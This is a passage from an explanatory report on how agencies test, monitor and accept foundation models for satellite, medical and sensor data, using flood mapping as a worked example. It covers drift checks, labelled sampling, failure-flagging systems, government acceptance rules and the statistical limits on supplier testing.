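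Judging images one at a time worked much worse. Six scores for single images had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, and a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images would also have flagged at least 83% of the familiar ones.

A two-sample test detects change, which may or may not be harmful. With a large enough batch, it will detect that fields are greener in June than in March, even if the flood maps are just as good. It can also miss harmful changes because, as the stress tests showed, some encoders' embeddings barely change when an image gets worse. Like input checks, it cannot detect a change in definitions.

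### Accuracy estimated from the model's confidence

A well-calibrated model's average confidence in its top answers should match its accuracy. If that average fell from 90% on last month's tiles to 83% on this month's, the agency would estimate that accuracy had also fallen to about 83%, without labelling any tiles.

A variant depends less on the model's confidence being well calibrated. The agency uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of tiles above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model was right on 90% of those tiles, and 90% of them had a confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. The share of this month's tiles above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy, so if only 82% exceed 0.62, the estimate is 82%.

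Both estimates can reflect a harder mix of familiar cases, such as more towns and less open farmland, if the model is less confident in towns. They become unreliable when the model is confidently wrong. In the cloud test described earlier, the satellite-trained encoders' average confidence would have overstated their accuracy by about 40 percentage points at severity 3. Steady average confidence is therefore poor evidence that a model still works, although a sudden drop is worth investigating.

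### Labelling a random sample

The most reliable method is to pick cases at random, determine their correct labels and count the model's errors. This can detect any kind of shift, including a change in definitions, as long as the labels follow the definition users now need.

Suppose the model had an accuracy of 90% when the agency accepted it, and the agency wants to know if it falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. The number of cases it needs is

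$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.90 - 0.85}\right)^2 \approx 252$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With about 250 labelled cases, the agency would raise an alarm if the model got fewer than about 87% of them right. Detecting a fall to 88% would take nearly 1,500 cases.

The formula assumes that cases are independent. If the agency labels five tiles from each satellite scene and errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 750 tiles from 150 scenes.

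Repeating the test every month also makes a false alarm more likely over time. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The agency can set a stricter threshold and label more cases, or confirm each alarm with a second sample before acting on it.

Random samples contain few examples of rare events. If one DNA variant in 100 is harmful, 250 random variants will include two or three harmful ones, far too few to estimate how many the model misses. The laboratory can sample flagged and unflagged variants separately and weight the results by how common each group is. This gives a precise estimate of false alarms, but finding missed variants may still require labeling many variants.

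The sample also has to include cases where the model was confident. Agencies often have experts review only the uncertain cases, so they miss the model's confident errors. The main drawback of this method is delay. An agency that needs four months to label 250 cases may produce bad maps for most of that time, so it still needs the faster checks.

### Flagging unfamiliar satellite images

Two research systems try to identify where a satellite model is likely to fail. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, TARDIS, which needs no labels from the new places. TARDIS passes known training images and a collection of new images through the model, then groups the images by the model's internal activations, which are similar to embeddings. If a group contains few training images, TARDIS provisionally labels the new images in it as unfamiliar. It then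 uses these labels to train a simple classifier that can screen later images quickly.

Ekim and colleagues tested it in 17 cases where they knew which images were unfamiliar. In 13 of them, its AUC was statistically indistinguishable from that of a classifier trained on the true labels. Its AUC was 1.00 for floods in the American Midwest when the training images showed floods in Nepal, and 0.89 for eastern Europe after training on western Europe. For motorways, a class left out of training, its AUC was 0.56, close to chance. The classifier trained on the true labels reached only 0.63 for motorways, so the model's activations must have contained little to distinguish them from the classes in training.

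The paper's comparison with other methods is less convincing. The reported average AUCs for TARDIS are 0.95 for unseen classes and 0.98 for other shifts, but the detailed results average about 0.88 and 0.95. The best competing method scored 0.93 and 0.95, so TARDIS may be worse than that method on unseen classes and no better on other shifts.

The team also applied TARDIS to a conventional network that maps farm boundaries, using images from 1,200 places around the world. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts and polar regions, which are rare in the farming data used to train the network. Nobody checked the maps in those places, and they may well have been correct, for example in showing few fields in the Sahara. An unfamiliar image is therefore a reason to check the map but doesn't prove that the map is wrong.

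SHRUG-FM, the system by Cohrs and colleagues, tries to predict failure directly. It combines three kinds of warning signal:

- how unusual a location's elevation, land cover and other physical conditions are compared with the pretraining data, and how many pretraining images came from nearby
- how far the image's embedding lies from 64 typical embeddings from pretraining
- how much several versions of the trained model disagree about the map

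A small decision tree learns from labelled maps which combinations of signals tend to precede a failure, defined for floods and burn scars as an F1 score below 0.6 and for landslides as one below 0.5. An analyst can read the tree and see why it rejected a map. The failure rates, in percent, were:

| | All maps | Best half, SHRUG-FM | Best half, best single signal | Best three-quarters, SHRUG-FM | Best three-quarters, best single signal |
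|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 22.3 | 20.3 |
| Floods | 21 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
| Landslides | 53 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

SHRUG-FM, which combines several signals, beat each signal used alone when Cohrs and colleagues averaged over all possible shares of accepted maps. But an agency has to choose one share, and at the two shares in the table, SHRUG-FM was clearly better only when the best half of the burn-scar maps was accepted. For floods, disagreement between models did about as well on its own. The landslide results come from only 68 test images.

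SHRUG-FM would help a flood agency find failed maps, but analysts would still have a lot of checking to do. Out of 100 maps, about 21 would fail. If analysts checked the 50 most doubtful, they would see about 16 of the failures and miss about 5. The flood images had little cloud, so these results do not show that SHRUG-FM would catch the confident errors that cloud caused in the stress tests.

Cohrs and colleagues recommend retuning the system regularly with new labels. They also ask developers to publish typical embeddings and summaries of the pretraining data with each model. Without these, users need access to the pretraining data itself to tell whether an image is unfamiliar to the model.

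### Responding to an alarm

The agency should decide how to respond before the model enters service, because stopping a flood map in the middle of a flood also has costs. The right response depends on which monitor raised the alarm:

| What the monitors show | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fail a format or range check | A new sensor, unit or software version | Fall back to the old method, correct the inputs and rerun known cases |
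| Embeddings have changed but accuracy on labelled cases has not | A harmless change, such as the season | Keep using the model and update the reference set |
| Accuracy has fallen in one kind of place | Terrain or buildings missing from training | Restrict the model to the places where it still passes |
| The model ranks cases well but its probabilities are off | A new scanner, or a change in how common the condition is | Recalibrate on recent labelled cases |
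| Accuracy has fallen everywhere and the inputs look normal | New definitions or faulty labels | Check the labels, then retrain and retest |

A model can be restricted simply by using only some of its outputs. In 2025, for example, forecasters could rely on AIFS for a hurricane's track while ignoring its estimate of the storm's strength. People who use the output need to know about the restriction, which is one reason to publish a list of faults, as ECMWF does.

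A fallback works only if someone keeps it running and it doesn't fail for the same reason as the model. ECMWF still runs the IFS, but AIFS takes its starting conditions from the same system, so an error in them could spoil both forecasts. If a flood agency's backup is a water index computed from the same satellite images as its model, cloud can obscure the images for both, and the agency might need radar or reports from the ground.

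Recalibration can be quick and effective. Local 10 reports that in August 2026 ECMWF added a light correction to AIFS's hurricane forecasts, which cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. Those tests used past storms, so the gain still has to be confirmed on new ones. The correction also applies only to the single-forecast version, so forecasters still can't trust the storm intensities in the ensemble.

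Retraining takes longer and produces a new model, which needs its own acceptance test as well as any official review. For example, before ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026, users had about four weeks to compare test forecasts from the new version with the current ones. ECMWF also published scores for the new version with starting conditions from both the old and the new IFS. An agency can do the same by running a new model in shadow mode, recording its outputs but not acting on them, until it has enough labelled cases to apply its acceptance criteria again.

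## Government testing and acceptance procedures

Before an agency can apply its acceptance criteria, someone has to decide which tests come first, who may approve the result, and which later changes require the approval to be reviewed. Government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union have written rules or advice on these points, but most of it covers AI in general. Agencies therefore have to work out how it applies to models that process images, DNA or sensor data.

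### From simulator to live use

The National Academies propose a detailed sequence of steps for Department of Energy uses where an error could do serious damage, such as controlling a fusion experiment or a power grid. For example, a model might read a grid's sensors and decide when to disconnect a line.

1. Engineers set numerical criteria for accuracy, stability and speed. One might be that the model must respond within 50 milliseconds.
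2. They connect the model to a detailed simulator. Each decision changes the simulated grid and therefore the next readings, so the engineers can see errors build up in a way that recorded data would not reveal.
3. They run the model on the control equipment it will use in service, while the grid is still simulated. This stage, called hardware in the loop, shows whether a slow processor or a delayed signal makes the model miss its deadline.
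4. They run the model in shadow mode on live data from the real grid.
5. They give the model control. A simpler backup controller takes over if the model is late or receives invalid or unfamiliar readings.
6. They requalify the model after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating conditions.

The early tests can do no harm, but each stage misses something. A simulator contains only the faults its builders thought of. Shadow mode uses real data, but it can't show how the grid would respond to the model's decisions, because nobody carries them out. The National Academies require a model to meet the criteria in the simulator and on the hardware before full deployment, but they don't explicitly require it to meet them in shadow mode. An agency should add that requirement, because shadow mode is the only stage before deployment that uses live data.

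A flood map doesn't control any equipment, so the agency can use a simpler version of this procedure. It first tests the model on images of past floods instead of in a simulator. It then replaces the hardware stage with a trial on its own computers, using the satellite operator's live feed. Finally, it runs the model in shadow mode during the next few floods.

The requirements also depend on the use. For exploratory research, the National Academies would accept reproducible results and checks of physical consistency. Regulatory uses also need calibrated uncertainty and a full record of how developers built the model, including the random seeds, the software, the hardware and digital fingerprints of the data sets. Real-time control needs guaranteed response times and a tested fail-safe as well.

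A model that fails under some conditions can still be useful under others. The National Academies propose confining it to the conditions for which there is enough evidence. Under other conditions, people could use it only for advice or exploration, or run it in shadow mode, until its developers retrain it or combine it with a physical simulation. This approach suits foundation models well because their performance varies so much between conditions. For example, the agency could use Prithvi to map farmland along rivers and another method in towns.

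However, an agency can overestimate a model's performance if it uses the same test results to choose the permitted conditions and to show that the model passes under them. Suppose a model detects 80% of the flooding in each of ten regions, the requirement is 85%, and each regional estimate has a standard error of 5 points. One or two regions will probably appear to pass by chance. If the agency permits the model only in those regions, the model will still detect only 80% of the flooding there. The agency should either define the permitted conditions before the test or confirm them on new floods.

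The sequence is advisory, and the methods it depends on are still immature. The National Academies conclude that the established methods for checking physical simulations have no direct equivalent for foundation models. They recommend that the department develop methods for checking these models before using them for control, protection or licensing.

### Defence and intelligence procedures

The US Department of Defense has both guidance and binding rules. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a 2024 framework for testing AI models, with companion frameworks for the surrounding system, the people who use it and operational tests. Separate tests make sense because an accurate model can still fail if other software feeds it the wrong image bands or analysts misread its maps. The department's 2025 guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*,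 has a section on the frameworks, and the CDAO still listed them in July 2026.

The frameworks guide what a test strategy should consider. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more force. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department still lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

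In a research project for the department's operational testers, Freeman, Adams and colleagues built a prototype program for testing AI models and applied the approach to classifiers of radio signals. Their paper, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), reports that building such a program for ordinary classifiers was fairly straightforward because much of the software already exists, but that testing generative models, or whole systems that interact with people, needs more research. The finding about classifiers is mildly encouraging for a flood agency, because its model classifies pixels.

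The project also measured combinatorial coverage, the share of possible combinations of conditions that appear in a data set. For pairs of conditions, Freeman and colleagues found coverage of 17.5% in a data set with a restricted range of radio frequencies and 100% in one with the full range. They also compared training and test sets to find combinations that appeared in only one of them. Before labeling any images, an agency can use the same measure to find which conditions are missing from its test floods. A model can still perform poorly on a test set with high coverage.

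The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and intelligence services, has the procedure closest to flood mapping. In September 2024, it announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models (NGA, 2024). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the pilot aimed to create a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are in national security work. MeriTalk's *NGA Launches New AI Accreditation Pilot* lists a standard evaluation framework and risk management among the pilot's goals.

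NGA accredits the methods a program uses to develop and test its models. This is like accrediting a medical laboratory, which gives patients reason to trust its work but doesn't prove that any one result is right. Good methods make good models more likely, but the same methods can produce models that behave differently in use (underspecification), so a buyer would still need to test the exact weights it receives. There seems to be no public account of how the pilot turned out or which programs have passed.

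### The UK framework

Britain's framework for testing AI, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers the whole public sector. A network of testers from different departments wrote it and released a beta version in June 2025, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). The framework separates testing, which covers the whole system, from evaluation, which covers the model.

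At the planning stage, teams record targets for measures such as precision, error rate and response time. They then check how well their data cover the expected situations, compare the model's results with the targets, and retest after new data, a new model release or a change in surrounding software. The amount of testing depends on the risk. A tool that corrects typing errors needs much less than one that diagnoses disease, which might need an outside audit.

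The framework is voluntary and lets each department set its own numerical targets. It can therefore cover everything from simple rules to chatbots, but a department could follow every step and still choose weak targets. The framework also recommends testing a system in new environments without explaining how different from the training data they should be, a choice that often determines the test result for a satellite or DNA model.

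### Medical models and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties its requirements more closely to a single use. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Under the draft, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question. It then assesses the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

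Suppose a company uses a pathology model to choose patients for a drug trial. If the model alone decides who gets a drug with dangerous side effects, the risk is high. If a laboratory test confirms every choice, the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence for it. The company plans its tests to match the risk, carries them out, records any departures from the plan and judges whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, collect more data, introduce safeguards, change the model or narrow its use. Narrowing its use resembles the confinement that the National Academies propose.

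The FDA can also approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Under final guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

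For example, a maker of pathology software might plan to support a new scanner. It could promise to run 300 old slides through both scanners and release the update only if the diagnosis changed for no more than three (these numbers are invented). Replacing the pretrained encoder would probably fall outside such a plan and need a new review.

Under the National Academies' sequence, a supplier may put off useful corrections if every change requires requalification. An agency can avoid this by planning for changes and deciding beforehand which short test is enough for each kind.

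| Procedure | What it judges | Force | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies' sequence | A system for one task and set of conditions | Advice | Published in 2025 |
| CDAO framework | An AI model, with separate guides for the system and its users | Guidance | Still listed in July 2026 |
| Defence manual | AI-enabled systems in operational and live-fire tests | Department policy | In effect since December 2024 |
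| NGA accreditation | A program's development and test methods | Pilot | Announced in 2024, with no results apparently public |
| UK framework | A system and the model inside it | Voluntary | Beta version released in June 2025 |
| FDA credibility assessment | A model's evidence for one question about a drug | Draft guidance | Issued in January 2025 |
| FDA change plan | Planned changes to a medical device | Binding on a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan | Final guidance since December 2024 |

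### How far general AI rules reach

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, but foundation models often don't fall into that category. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations specifically to model weather or physical systems, which falls outside the rules if it cannot generate those kinds of output and can do only a narrow set of tasks well.

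Prithvi produces embeddings and, after adaptation, maps, so it doesn't meet the output condition however much computation its training took. DNA models are less clear, because they can generate long strings of letters. But the Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and these uses hardly apply to strings of bases. The guidelines also allow exceptions for models that are unusually general or unusually narrow. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

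Sensor models that answer questions about readings in words are often built on a large language model, so they may involve a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer who modifies such a model takes on a supplier's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The original supplier must still give the developer documentation on the model's intended tasks, inputs, outputs and training data sources, unless an open-source exemption applies. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, though suppliers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

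A flood agency buying a specialised satellite model can't count on receiving any of this documentation, so it has to ask for it in the contract. The exclusion covers only the duties on general-purpose models, so a medical product built on an excluded model may still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

In the United States, the rules for federal agencies depend on how a model is used rather than its type. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, set them out in an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo excludes national security systems, and its required risk practices don't apply to the intelligence services, which include the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). For other agencies, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with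 a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

A flood map that alone determines where rescue boats go would very likely qualify. If analysts use the map only to choose which districts to survey first, whether it qualifies depends on how much they rely on it. A use can still qualify even if a person approves each decision.

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the costs, and whether the data suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, OMB requires agencies to monitor for changes in the system, its data or how people use it. Agencies must also train operators, provide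 a fail-safe where practicable and, when appropriate, give people affected by a decision access to human review.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. But OMB sets no minimum number of test cases and no measure of accuracy, so two agencies could comply with tests of very different strength. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

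Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, expects agencies to apply this discretion unevenly, because some have large technical teams and others are still setting up basic procedures. The compliance plans that Langevin examined do not show whether the Department of Homeland Security or the General Services Administration granted any waivers. Langevin also cites a 2023 study whose researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules, so the gap between rules and practice predates the current memo.

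### Buying a model without access to its weights

Many suppliers keep their weights and training data secret. An agency then can't compare the model with a randomly initialised copy, inspect its embeddings or check whether the training data includes the floods in its test set. OMB still requires the agency to test the model by other means, such as sending queries to the supplier's service and examining the outputs, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back.

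The agency should keep the labels and do the scoring itself, because a supplier that receives both images and labels can tune the model to them, even if it only means to investigate a few mistakes. Ideally, the supplier also provides a locked copy of the model that runs on the agency's computers without a network connection, so the images stay private too. If the model runs only on the supplier's computers, the agency can hide the test images among many others, but it should assume that it can't use them again for a fully independent test.

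A supplier that submits enough versions of a model can pass a test by luck, even if the labels stay secret. Suppose a contract requires an IoU of 0.65 and a model's true average is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.03 on the agency's test set. One attempt has about a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier submits 20 versions that are no better, and the errors in their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. Versions of one model usually make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the agency should still limit the number of attempts and keep some floods for a final test.

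A contract can secure much of the information that the agency can't get by testing. OMB advises agencies to record where a supplier's training data came from, to check that the supplier has not trained on known test data, and to forbid it to use government data for its commercial products without permission. For a satellite model, the agency could also ask for:

- the date when the training data end, so that it can test on later floods
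- the expected bands, units and processing version
- a summary of the regions and seasons in the pretraining data, with typical embeddings if possible
- a fixed version of the model, and notice before any change
- the right to publish faults and to run the tests again
- a duty to fix failures whether they come from the pretrained model or the adaptation

The last item matters because the cause of a failure can be very hard to find. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, points out that a failure may come from the base model, the adaptation or the interaction between them. If different companies supplied the base model and the adaptation, each can blame the other.

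An agency can check whether a supplier has kept its promise not to change the model without seeing the weights. It can send the same 50 old images to the service each week and compare the new maps with the original maps. Tiny differences may come from different hardware, so the contract should state how much difference is acceptable. A larger difference means that the supplier has changed something. Identical maps don't prove that nothing has changed, but a retrained network would be very unlikely to reproduce all 50.

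If the supplier won't share its model and the agency won't share its labelled flood data, an independent laboratory can hold both, run the tests, and return only the scores and an agreed description of the failures. The National Academies suggest shared test facilities of this kind for work with industry. The Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring suppliers to take part in benchmark tests before the Defense Department awards a contract, when the buyer still has the most bargaining power.

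The two sides and the laboratory need to agree in writing on what the test will establish. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes "evaluation cards" that record the claims about a system, their limits and the details of the test. Kitware is developing the cards for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that seeks mathematical guarantees of AI performance. A card makes it easier to notice that a test set comes from the wrong region, but it can't make up for the mismatch.

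### Cost, delay and scarce labels

Testing takes time and money, and delay can do harm. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". If an agency's present method finds 60% of flooded farmland and a new model would find 80%, an agency that waits a year for a perfect test will use worse maps during that year.

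That is a good reason to compare a model with the method it would replace rather than demand perfection. It is a weaker reason to skip testing, because the agency doesn't yet know whether the 80% holds in its own district. Shadow mode also makes waiting less harmful, since the agency keeps using the old method while it gathers evidence about the new one. In an emergency, the agency could show analysts both maps and mark the new one as unproven.

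Labels are harder to economise on. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) indicates what large-scale labelling can cost an agency. For floods, time can be a tighter limit than money. An agency with three suitable floods a year would need eight years to collect 24. It can shorten the wait by sharing labelled flood images with agencies in similar regions, or by labelling archived images of floods that happened after the supplier's training data end.

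The agency also needs fewer labels to confirm that a better model meets its requirement. Suppose the model must find at least 85% of flooded farmland, and results vary between floods with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the model finds 95% on average, about 5 labeled floods are enough for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to exceed 85%. If it finds 87%, the agency needs about 64. When a small test is inconclusive, the agency can sometimes save money by looking for a better model instead of labeling more floods.

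The Air Force report from the National Academies says that adaptations of a foundation model may need less testing than systems built from scratch, but that weaknesses in the base model can spread to everything built on it. Results from shared tests of input handling or response time may well carry over from one use to the next, but accuracy often doesn't, as Prithvi's results in towns and on farmland show.

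Heavy procedures can also misdirect effort. A small agency might spend months on forms and have no resources left for labels, although it would learn far more about the maps from labels. The UK framework matches the work to the risk, which is sensible as long as the agency judges risk by the decision and its consequences. If it judges risk by how familiar the software seems, it will test too little when a well-known model is put to a new use.

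There is also no consensus on how often to retest deployed models, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which asks the Defense Department to study the question.

### An assurance argument for flood maps

The flood agency can now set out its case for using a model. It still intends to use the model to map open water on farmland along large rivers, within four days of a cloud-free satellite pass, so that analysts can choose which districts to survey from the air. The maps do not determine who gets rescued or compensated.

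Prithvi did relatively well on river floods and cropland, so the agency has a reason to try it but needs its own evidence for farmland along its rivers. It labels 24 floods that supplied no training data and sets the criteria before running the test once. It then runs the model in shadow mode for 11 more floods. All the criteria and results below are illustrative.

| Claim | Criterion | Evidence | Gap |
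|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds flooded farmland | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 85% | Average 90%, interval 86.6% to 93.4% | It found under 70% in two floods, both in orchards |
| Most of the marked area is flooded | Lower end of the interval is at least 50% | Average 58%, interval 51.7% to 64.3% | The archive contains few small floods |
| It is better than the present water index | Lower end of the interval for the gain in IoU is above 0.02 | Average gain 0.06, interval 0.026 to 0.094 | Cloud blocks both methods |
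| Maps arrive in time | At least 90% arrive within four days | 11 of 11 in shadow mode | Too few maps to establish 90% |
| The software rejects wrongly formatted images | It rejects all 12 altered test files | 12 of 12 | Faults that nobody thought to test |

Each flood counts as one case in the intervals. The share of flooding found has a standard deviation of 8 points between floods, so with 24 floods the interval extends about 3.4 points on either side of 90%.

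The average passes even with the two orchard floods included. Trees probably hid the water, and the intended use is open farmland, but the agency did not exclude orchards before the test. It can now rule out using the model on orchards as a precaution. It should not recalculate the average without the two floods and present the higher figure as the result.

All 11 maps arrived on time, but that is too few to prove the claim about timing. At 95% confidence, the true share of late maps could still be as high as 24%. The agency would need 29 maps in a row without a late one to show that at least 90% arrive on time. It could extend shadow mode until then, or accept the limited evidence for now and have analysts prepare a map with the water index whenever the model's map is not ready by the third day. The official who accepts the risk should see both options in writing.

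The agency also checks which pairs of conditions the test covered. It divides its territory into north, centre and south, the floods into spring and autumn, and the fields into bare soil and standing crops. That gives 6 pairs of region and season, 6 of region and field, and 4 of season and field, or 16 in all. The 24 test floods cover 14 of them. The two missing pairs are north with autumn and north with standing crops, so the agency allows the model in the north only for spring floods on bare soil. In other conditions there, it runs the model in shadow mode.

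A reviewer from outside the project then looks for ways the argument might fail. One weakness is that the archive contains mainly large floods, because analysts mapped the floods that newspapers reported. The agency plans to label the next five small floods and tells analysts not to treat an empty map as proof that a small river stayed within its banks. The reviewer also asks where the reference maps came from. If the people who drew them had seen the model's output, they may have copied its errors, and the agency would need some floods relabelled without that output.

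The agency therefore approves the model for open farmland, with the limits on orchards and the north, and keeps the water index as a backup. It also decides in advance what will reopen the case:

| Change | What the agency repeats |
|---|---|
| New weights, even from the same training data | The full test, on floods that the supplier has not seen, followed by shadow mode |
| A new satellite or processing version | Input checks and a comparison of old and new images of the same places, then the full test if the maps differ by more than an agreed amount |
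| A new threshold for marking water, within a range agreed beforehand | A short test on recent labelled floods |
| A new region, season or type of land | A test on labelled floods under those conditions |
| Accuracy below the criterion in a routine labelled sample | A second sample, with the model restricted or suspended if that confirms the fall |
| A new decision based on the maps | The whole argument, starting with the intended use |

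The last change, a new use for the maps, is the easiest to miss because the software stays the same. If an official starts using the maps to decide which farmers receive compensation, finding 90% of the flooded land is no longer good enough unless farmers can appeal. The maps would also support many claims for fields that stayed dry, because only 58% of the land they mark as flooded was flooded.
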